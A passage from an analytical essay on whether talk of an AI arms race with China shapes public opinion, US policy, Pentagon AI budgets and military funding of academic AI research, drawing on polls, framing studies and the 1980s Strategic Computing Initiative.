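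*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Most preferred stricter regulation of AI even if it might mean giving up the lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question included that risk. The firm found similar results in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

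This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the critics' claim. The question included the argument that opponents of regulation use, and most voters rejected it. But Change Research included the argument in every respondent's question, so the result doesn't show how many people it persuaded. To use invented numbers, if 75 percent would have wanted stricter rules without any mention of China and 55 percent wanted them with it, the argument would have reduced support by 20 percentage points while still leaving a majority in favor. A pollster could measure the real effect by including the argument for only half the sample.

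Other polls agree with Change Research's, though campaigners commissioned some of them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes one done for the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. In an older AI Policy Institute poll, reported by Time, voters preferred developing AI with guardrails by a wide margin to stopping development or leaving the industry alone. In the same poll, 63 percent thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries, so some of these voters must also have wanted to hinder China.

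The questions about regulation also don't cover weapons. A voter can want both strict rules for chatbots and a large budget for military drones, and might reject the race with China as a reason to loosen the rules but accept it as a reason to fund the drones. This gap is important because the critics' case concerns military work, and majority support for stricter rules at home would not protect researchers from a growing military budget.

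Some people in the technology industry apparently think public opinion can still be changed. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. The spending suggests what the group hoped to achieve, but it doesn't show whether the videos changed public opinion.

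### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Most of these surveys covered only Americans. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people about military AI, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch analysed the answers in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses on a seven-point scale, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

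That looks much more favourable than the results of a 2020 Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries. According to *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, 17 percent were unsure about autonomous weapons and 75 percent of the rest were opposed. The difference should not be credited to race talk, because the countries were not the same, the newer question described a defensive system, and Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime.

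Jungherr and his co-authors found that, with other attitudes held constant, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Each additional point on the scale of perceived AI risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.45 points for perceived benefits and 0.17 for hawkish views on the use of force.

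Jungherr and colleagues suggest that the reason may be a perceived security dilemma. People who consider AI powerful and dangerous may want their own country to have it because they expect enemies to use it. People who rate both the risks and the benefits highly may instead just think AI is important. The survey asked everyone only once, so it can't show which explanation is right or whether fear of AI causes support for military AI.

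The result is compatible with Zhang and Dafoe's finding that readers became less keen on military AI after a warning about war. The risks in the newer survey were unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. A person who fears that AI will take over may draw a different conclusion about military AI from someone who fears that an arms race will lead to war, so campaigners who warn about AI in general can't assume they are turning people against its military use.

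Jungherr and colleagues found no link between distrust of China and support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. One would expect such a link if the arms-race frame worked by making people fear China. Distrust of Russia did go with greater support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. A nearby invasion seems to have mattered more to Europeans than a technological rivalry between two distant powers. However, the separate measure of hawkishness may have captured some of the effect of distrusting China.

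### What legislators respond to

Public opinion may matter less than lawmakers' opinions. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". An experiment on politicians gives some reason to doubt that mentioning China works so well everywhere.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment from late 2021, in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. They sent each office one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, some offered expert information, and some only introduced the think tank. Some were about technological competition and others about ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was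 about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI policy.

Compared with the plain introduction, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economic competition. In a later account, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the two researchers add that this was true regardless of party. They had expected more interest in competition, because so many policy debates treat AI as a tool of innovation.

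Sacks could still be right about Washington. State legislators do not vote on the defence budget, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT made AI a major political issue. The experiment also measured attention, and a legislator can click on a link about China without supporting any policy. The arms-race story is more common in Congress, but members use it to support very different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, who warned that America was close to losing the race because China was building coal-fired power plants.

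Politicians also hear rival arguments. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as the most prominent in AI policy, so a member of Congress who hears about China will usually hear about jobs and discrimination too. Opponents of state AI laws often use the race framing, arguing that such laws will make the country fall behind China. Yet 57 percent of House and Senate aides in one survey wanted a combination of federal and state rules instead of a single federal mandate (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026).

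## How the arms-race frame reaches budgets and laws

Companies have cited the AI race since 2017 to ask for contracts, trade restrictions and lighter rules, and they have got some of what they wanted. But Congress has not been as generous as a speaker on the podcast Computer Says Maybe suggested in the boldest version of the critics' claim, which is that politicians who talk of beating China get "infinite resources and effectively blank checks" for military AI. By late 2026 Congress had not agreed to fund most of what the Pentagon wanted for AI and drones in 2027. A year earlier it had dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws, although the ban's supporters warned that China would win without it.

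### Who uses the frame, and how often

For *Mainframes* (2020), researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019. They looked for any description of AI as a contest, from "arms race" and "Sputnik Moment" to a "battle for talent" between companies. They sorted these descriptions by whether the writer or speaker wanted to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the frame itself.

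The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, the year of the open letter on autonomous weapons. Most uses of the frame were meant to explain rather than to motivate action. The people who used it to motivate action came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad. This fits the critics' account, since the Americans in this group were largely people who sell to the government, vote on its budgets or spend them.

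*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise on 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources. Among the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, it found 1,702 uses of the competition frame, or about 1.4 per hundred articles. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four frames studied. Another of the four, "killer robots", was almost as common as competition in 2015. By 2020 competition appeared 728 times and killer robots 96 times, so journalists had kept writing about a race but lost interest in the weapons that the 2015 letter was about.

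The 1.4 figure is rough. The search only counted words such as "rivalry" or "arms race" within 20 characters of "AI", so it missed articles that made the comparison at greater length. It also picked up a lot of business talk. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) carried 509 of the 1,702 uses, and company press releases about competition probably refer to commercial rivals more often than to China's military.

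Both counts end before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch. They measured attention to AI, not use of the arms-race frame, but if the frame's share of coverage had stayed the same, readers would have met it ten times as often.

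Legislators heard a related argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Sam Altman talked about small businesses to connect American values with freedom to develop AI. Another speaker warned against copying China's regulations, which shows that people can use China to argue against rules even when nobody mentions a race.

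### What companies asked for

Researchers disagree about who drives talk of an AI arms race. He and Heeks point to state actors and policy pundits. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, focuses on the technology industry and traces how it invoked a race with China from 2017 to 2025. One of the four set out much of the argument in the publication *Transformer*, which Hashim edits.

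At first the big consumer companies mainly wanted the government to leave them alone. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the country restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing also included a reply in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, which was that it would strengthen Chinese companies.

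Defence suppliers seeking government contracts pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Both companies won contracts, including a $249 million deal for Scale AI in 2022 and up to $10 billion for Palantir. This fits the critics' account, but it doesn't show that the speeches won the contracts, because the Pentagon might have bought the same software from companies that said nothing about China.

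The evidence is better for export controls. Eric Schmidt's commission asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to that equipment and to advanced chips. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the work on these controls to a handful of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human existence at Oxford and worked at the commission. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became, in 2021 and 2022, a concern that China might reach AGI first.

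In this case, named people believed in the race and then helped write the policy. But according to Transformer, key members of the administration became increasingly worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the first controls. Fear of losing a race to AGI therefore better explains why the administration kept and extended the controls than why it introduced them.

By 2025 the race had become an argument for many different policies. When the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response, including in every proposal. It cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

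The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls this newer phase "AI arms race 2.0". Companies had earlier cited the race to resist measures such as a federal data-protection law and the antitrust bills of 2022. Now it also helped them get public investment, subsidies and export controls. AI Now thinks the government will want less work on targeted advertising and more on national security in return. If so, race talk could push researchers toward military work without any increase in the military budget, because their employers would owe the government a favour. But AI Now infers this bargain from speeches and company policies, and says its terms are still unclear.

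Companies that want America to win the AI race disagree about which policies would help. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia called them "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need them. The Biden administration tightened the controls and the Trump administration loosened them, and both described their policy as a way to win. Because both sides used the arms-race frame, it can't explain why one of them prevailed. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the loosening partly to American technology executives who could earn little more under the controls and looked abroad.

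Companies' access to government may explain more than the arms-race slogan does. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, became the White House's science and technology director, and Karp's adviser Jacob Helberg became an under secretary of state. Altman and Karp each gave $1 million to President Trump's inauguration fund, as did companies including Nvidia, Amazon and Meta. Officials who come from these companies may already share their view of China and not need a slogan to persuade them.

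### The race as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI arms race. His main objection is that giving up oversight gains a country very little. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that dropped its safeguards might gain a lead of only a few months and then face rivals with equally dangerous systems. He also disputes that regulation slows companies down much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors.

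Companies have nonetheless used the argument against state AI laws. In its 2025 comments, OpenAI wrote that such laws could undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. In 2024, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

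California's governor vetoed SB 1047 mainly, by his own account, because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was, so the veto is weak evidence of the arms-race frame's influence. The clearest national test of the frame was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, with supporters warning that the country would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, but it did not become law.

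Some people who accept the frame also support rules. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI, and he also called for safeguards. Many Democrats in Congress argue that well-designed rules would help America lead.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where Xi Jinping has told officials to take "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. The Chinese government's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement for companies to get a licence in advance, but kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and the demand that AI follow "core socialist values". Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to guess at motives because the government deliberates in private. It might have dropped the licence requirement simply to grow the country's AI industry.

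*How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) argues that each power's strategy depends on its own constitution, laws and institutions as well as on its rivals. The fate of the ban on state laws fits this argument, since the same warning about China was enough to get the ban through one chamber of Congress but not to make it law.

The arms-race frame may affect policy more by keeping some options off the agenda than by winning votes. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, found minimal attention to events or evidence that pointed to social and ethical problems. In 2026, at an event with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote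 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Yet the White House was considering Bessent to lead talks with China on AI, and by November Trump and Xi were discussing the subject themselves.

### What the Pentagon has asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines deregulation with military adoption. It aims to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, build data centres faster and speed up government purchases of AI, especially for the Pentagon. It recommends that the Pentagon work out which AI skills its staff need, create a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and list the tasks it most wants to automate. It also recommends that the Pentagon arrange priority access to private companies' computers in a national emergency and turn the senior military colleges, which train officers alongside civilian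 students, into centres of AI research. The plan does not order any particular weapon or provide any money.

According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, or about 31 percent a year. That growth was fast, but it fell short of the fivefold increase that Schmidt's commission recommended in 2021.

The 2027 request is much larger. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and for a programme to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services.

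| Part of the 2027 request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal": computing infrastructure | 46.0 |
| Building AI into equipment, systems and office work | 6.8 |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 |
| AI research and development | 2.2 |
| Other items | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **58.5** |

The Pentagon's new AI total covers more than the $1.8 billion for 2024 did, so the 32-fold increase overstates how much the request grew. If the 2024 figure was mostly for research, it should be compared with the $2.2 billion for research in 2027, which is about a fifth more. If it also covered putting AI to use, the comparable 2027 figure is $9 billion, or five times as much. The AI Arsenal is new, and the department calls it a multi-year investment, which may be why the figure is higher than the $29.5 billion that DefenseScoop reported. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals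 $4.2B request* describes one new line for AI infrastructure that had no funding in 2025, 2026 or the regular 2027 budget.

The overview lists $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance" and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, but $39.2 billion is included in both figures, so the combined total is $68.4 billion. Much of this would buy remotely piloted aircraft and defences against enemy drones, which may contain little AI.

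Reports on military AI also mix amounts from different stages of spending. A request is what the president asks Congress for, and an appropriation is what Congress allows. The Pentagon obligates money when it makes a legally binding promise to pay, usually by signing a contract or placing an order, and the payment may come years later. A contract's "potential" value is its ceiling, the most the government could order over the contract's life.

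Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pentagon requests $100 million for targeting software and Congress appropriates $60 million. Officials then sign a five-year contract with a ceiling of $500 million and order $20 million of work in the first year. A headline could give any of these four figures, but the government would have promised to pay only $20 million. The "up to $10 billion" in Palantir's contract is also a ceiling, so it can't be compared directly with one year's AI budget.

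All the sums in the table are requests, and $46 billion, almost four-fifths of the total, depends on the special budget bill that Congress had not passed. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, warns that the Pentagon has been spending tens of billions of dollars on new technologies at "breakneck speed". That claim covers new technologies in general, whereas sums of that size in the budgets for AI alone were still mostly requests.

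### Whether the frame caused the spending

The Pentagon was interested in AI before most of the public talk of a race began. It set up Project Maven in April 2017, three months before China published its AI plan and five months before Putin's remark, so the later headlines about an AI race with China can't have caused the programme. But rivalry mattered from the start, because Robert Work, who created Maven, was already worried about what rivals might do with AI.

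The wars in Ukraine and Iran are the obvious alternative explanation for the drone request. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. Officials had pointed to Ukraine, where both armies depend on drones, and the United States had just fought Iran. Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) connected the request to the drones and air defences used in that war. In its *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) slides, the Department of War called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and promised to protect American troops from them, without mentioning China on the drone slide.

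China was nevertheless part of the reason for buying drones. Breaking Defense notes that the group absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era initiative to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. Replicator began before the war with Iran and makes most sense as preparation for a conflict with China. But officers plan for such a war because of the rivalry itself, and would do so even if politicians never spoke of an arms race.

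The AI Arsenal is more likely to be an effect of the frame. Neither war showed that the Pentagon needed $46 billion of computing infrastructure, and the department justifies the spending as a way to build "an enduring strategic advantage". The main rival explanation is that AI had become much more useful. The big American technology companies were building data centres mainly because they expected customers to want AI, and a Pentagon that wanted to run the same models on secret data would need secure computers of its own. Internal planning papers could help to settle the matter. The improvement in AI explains the Arsenal's size if officials worked it out from the tasks they wanted to run, while the race explains it if they started from estimates of China's computing power.

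Other countries are also spending more. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, argues that governments have become afraid to rely on others for crucial technologies as the international security order deteriorates. That fear could raise military AI budgets even in countries that could not win a race against the United States or China.

Transformer accepts that some of those who promote the race are sincere, while others want contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments. A person can have both kinds of motive. After publishing "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a reason to promote the race, but someone who believed his forecast would also make those investments. Critics could raise a similar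 question about Transformer, which discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that it says shaped Biden's policy. A lobbyist's sincerity affects how far to trust their claims about China, but not how easily they can influence a budget.

Much of what the arms-race frame has helped to justify has nothing to do with weapons. UTS (2025) cites three events of May 2025 as signs of a new phase in the rivalry: the Senate's "Winning the AI Race" hearing, an American ban on Huawei's AI chips, and large chip deals in the Middle East. It describes the contest as one over standards, adoption and digital infrastructure. European governments have used the language of competition to raise money for computing. The European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories", and President Emmanuel Macron announced about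 €110 billion in investment pledges for France. President Trump's Genesis Mission is an AI-for-science programme. Some researchers may therefore do civilian work with money justified by the race with China.

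## How military grants steer academic AI research

A race over civilian technology can also bring in money for military research. In the early 1980s, many American politicians feared losing a commercial race in computing to Japan, an ally. That fear led to a billion-dollar Pentagon programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran for ten years and supported many leading AI laboratories. Because its results are known, the programme is a useful test of the last link in the causal chain.

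### A race with Japan

The programme belonged to DARPA, the Pentagon agency for high-risk research, which by 1985 was the largest single funder of computer science in the United States. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) tells the programme's history from interviews and documents. DARPA commissioned the book, argued with the two historians over control of the text, and later withdrew its support. The book is critical enough to suggest that they kept their independence.

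In 1981, Japan unveiled its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for AI. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted more money because he thought advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready to be combined. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, he justified the cost by pointing to Japan and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

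Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, both went to see the Japanese work and concluded that it was far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he admitted later. Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, an aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He recommended substantially more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year.

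This is better evidence that a race story moved money than most of the evidence about the race with China, because the official who told the story later explained why. Roland and Shiman still treat Japan as one of four causes, alongside President Reagan's defence build-up, the belief shared by DARPA's researchers that the technology was ready, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. Researchers as well as politicians raised the alarm about Japan, and some of them had asked for the programme that would later steer their work. Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computer science laboratory at MIT, feared that the Japanese would bring American ideas to market first, so he wrote to the heads of computer companies and visited the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

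The race was commercial, but the money came from the defence budget, so it had to be spent on something for the armed forces. Kahn wanted to fund promising research and see what came of it, but Cooper insisted on products that generals and members of Congress could picture. While Kahn was in hospital in the autumn of 1983, Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to DARPA, rewrote the plan at Cooper's request. The final version had one main application for each service: a driverless scout vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and software to help navy commanders plan battles. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes these as systems "intended to appeal to the military services".

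The list of research topics shrank as military applications came to dominate the plan. Kahn's first proposal had sixteen topics in AI, a draft of May 1983 had twelve, and the final plan had four: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA tied each topic to the applications. The army's vehicle needed vision, the pilot's assistant needed speech, the navy's software needed natural language, and all three needed expert systems. Researchers in other areas could still apply for DARPA's ordinary grants, since the new money was added to the existing budget, but most of the growth in funding was outside those grants.

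DARPA's planners also expected civilian products, including machine intelligence for the home. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, they wrote that industry needed engineers familiar with the technology "now resident in leading university laboratories".

### What the demonstrations did to the research

The land vehicle was an ambitious project, meant to drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its way by landmarks, inspect a target and report back. DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build it and gave separate contracts, mostly to universities, for research on computer vision.

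DARPA required Martin Marietta to prove its progress in demonstrations and kept adding more of them. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. The engineers chose safe, narrow software to be sure of passing each test. One program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its makers could not try it in a car park. The university researchers were supposed to use the vehicle for their own experiments, but the engineers were too busy preparing for the next demonstration. Chuck Thorpe, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

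Some of DARPA's managers had the same worry. They paid Carnegie Mellon to turn a Chevrolet van into a moving laboratory called Navlab, with room for computers and graduate students. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second, and it could fail without embarrassing anyone. Martin Marietta's vehicle reached 20 kilometres an hour in November 1987 and steered around plastic rubbish bins. The army had never shown much interest in the vehicle, and one officer complained that anything so large, slow and white would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988.

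The military goals distorted the company's work much more than the universities'. Academic researchers took the money, got a second vehicle, and mostly kept working on the problems that interested them. But the pull toward military use continued after the cancellation. Carnegie Mellon built its next Navlab on an army truck, with money from a later Pentagon programme for unmanned ground vehicles, and used a faculty member's Honda for the one after that.

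DARPA spent almost exactly $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. The program never produced the general machine intelligence that Kahn had hoped for, though several of its components worked.

| Project | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | Scout for the army without a driver | Cancelled in 1988, while Navlab continued |
| Pilot's Associate | Help air force pilots with navigation and tactics | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
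| Battle management | Help the navy plan fleet operations | The navy used two of the expert systems |
| Speech and natural language | Let people talk and write to computers | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |
| DART, added later | Plan military transport | Helped move an army corps from Europe to the Gulf in 1990 |

In the late 1980s DARPA added some of its programme's most plainly military work, including a project to cut the time needed to revise the American plan for nuclear war from 18 months to three days. Over the same years, however, it moved its work on fast computers into a government-wide programme for large scientific calculations, which had civilian as well as military uses. Japan never overtook the United States, whose lead in AI grew during the decade. Cooper and Kahn's own assessment of the Japanese would have suggested this outcome even without DARPA's programme.

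### The refusals of the 1980s

The main organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of an electronic discussion among staff at a Xerox research centre in 1981. Its members argued that anyone working for the programme, even on chip design or theories of the mind, would end up contributing to "killer robots". They also thought AI far too unreliable to be trusted with weapons, above all nuclear ones. Many suspected that Strategic Computing was a front for the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Roland and Shiman found no evidence that it was. Cooper doubted that the shield would work and was glad to hand its research to another office.

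The protest did not stop the funding, and it deterred few applicants. Most computer scientists welcomed a programme that added to their funding without taking any away. The group's opposition even raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, where officers liked the sound of the machines the protesters described. The killer robots did not appear by 1993, but that was because the technology, which the protesters had rightly called unreliable, fell short.

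Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for one of IBM's most important computers, warned in a Defense Science Board report of December 1984 of "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody was ready to solve. He did not object to military work, and suggested other computing research that he thought would serve the armed forces better. His point also applies to researchers' own choices, because a grant can pay them to spend their best years on the wrong problem even if they have no moral objection to its purpose.

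Physicists went further than the computer scientists and organised a boycott. In 1985 groups at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. Thousands of scientists and engineers signed it, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments. The signatures gave the programme's critics in Congress a strong argument, and Congress repeatedly approved less money than Reagan requested. But the programme's cost and doubts about whether the missile shield could work also contributed to the cuts, and research continued into the 1990s. Most of the money went to companies and government laboratories, which the professors' boycott barely affected.

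The physicists could also refuse military money more easily than computer scientists could. They could apply to the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and many signatories would never have sought missile-defence money. A computer scientist who turned down DARPA gave up the field's biggest funder. When Congress forced through general spending cuts in the mid-1980s, Reagan protected missile defence, and computer scientists lost more funding from programmes such as Strategic Computing as a result.

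### What the Pentagon puts in its grant calls

Academics who take military money usually answer a published call for proposals, often for what the Pentagon labels basic research, meaning research without a specific product in mind. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined such calls in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. They started with 46,175 funding calls from a US government website and kept only the Pentagon's PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the text, find calls that the Pentagon reissued from year to year, and sort passages into 40 topics. They then closely read a selection of calls, chosen for what they might reveal, and did not try to estimate how common military aims were.

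The quoted grant calls are often explicit about their military aims. For the 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the Pentagon asked for "blue sky" research but wanted it to relate to long-term national security needs. The fellows were to train students "for the defense workforce". In a call to historically Black colleges and universities, the army suggested that research on laser sensing could help artillery find its targets. Another call sought basic research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things" and offered successful applicants a route to further funding for applied work.

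Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets researchers regard their work as unconnected with war, even as they learn to describe their problems as the military does. Carnegie Mellon, where Gururaja works, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon. Its computer science school has debated the difference between weapons research and other military research. The second category included a tactical vehicle named Crusher, because the university itself had not put weapons on it.

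Universities also influence the Pentagon, which is why three researchers call the relationship "mutual enlistment". The military draws researchers into its plans, while they shape what it thinks is possible and worth buying. In 2017 and 2018, Pentagon officials wrote of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and told applicants for several grants not to use it. Within a few years they were including AI in grant calls on mathematics, neuroscience and materials. New techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after becoming popular among academics. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, described a similar closeness to DARPA's computing office, IPTO, in the 1980s, saying that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves".

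Academics seem to have a good deal of influence over methods, but the Pentagon has more influence over what the methods are for. In the neuroscience part of the 2016 Bush fellowship, for example, the Pentagon wanted devices that connect brains to computers, partly to help soldiers recover from brain injuries. In later calls, it wanted such devices to connect soldiers with AI systems, so neuroscientists who hoped to treat the injured had less to apply for.

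These documents also use the race framing. In a 2020 call for social science, the Pentagon wrote that, whether or not AI brings power, the world "finds itself in a race to develop and deploy these technologies". In 2019, DARPA asked for ideas to give American forces "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". But in 2010, before most of the talk about racing China, DARPA was already asking for a camera that could recognise what people were doing and alert soldiers. Officials wanted such work before the framing became common, though the framing may have given them a new reason to fund it.

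It is also unclear how much the wording of a grant changes what a researcher does. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's computing office used to tell universities how to label their research so that it would sell in Washington, and sometimes rewrote their proposals for them. A computer scientist can add a paragraph on targeting and then do the work already planned. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing what researchers published before and after they took the money, and checking any change against the work of similar researchers who had other funders. Widder and colleagues read the grant calls but not the research that followed. They do cite an earlier study, which two of them worked on, that found that the course and culture of research on computers and human language changed when the Pentagon switched from patient funding to regular scored tests.

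Gururaja notes in the acknowledgements that military funding partly supports his own work, though not this paper. This is a small piece of counterevidence, because at least one researcher could take money from the Pentagon and publish a severe criticism of how the Pentagon spends it.

### How much of the money is military

In 2022 the Pentagon accounted for 41.2 percent of federal spending on research and development. Most of that money pays for building, testing and improving equipment. Less than a tenth goes to basic and applied research combined, and basic research gets about a third as much as applied. Basic research is therefore at most about 2.5 percent of the Pentagon's research and development spending, or roughly 1 percent of the federal total.

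Pentagon funding is too small to steer American science as a whole, but it is spread unevenly. Carnegie Mellon, one of the world's main centres for AI and robotics, receives more of it than all but two universities. A department that depends on one funder for two-fifths of its research would find it hard to give up that money.

*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) reports that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI spending rose 16-fold, from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, when it made up 95 percent of the federal total. These figures are contract ceilings, not sums spent. By another count, which Widder and colleagues use, defence spending on AI nearly tripled that year. Neither count separates universities from companies, which limits their use for measuring academic funding.

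Other governments are also increasing their military research. Canada plans to raise defence research and development by 85 percent and has named AI as a key sector. The European Union and its members are expanding their military research budgets, and most NATO countries have agreed to spend 5 percent of national income on defence by 2035. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia expect academics' funding to become increasingly tied to the military as a result.

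They are probably right about the direction, but growth rates don't show how much pressure researchers are under. That depends at least as much on civilian funding as on how much the military offers. Suppose defence supplied 4 percent of a country's research money. An 85 percent rise would take its share to about 7 percent, and most researchers could still do without it. If the government instead cut civilian grants by half, many more might have to turn to the military even though its budget had not grown.

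### Whether to refuse

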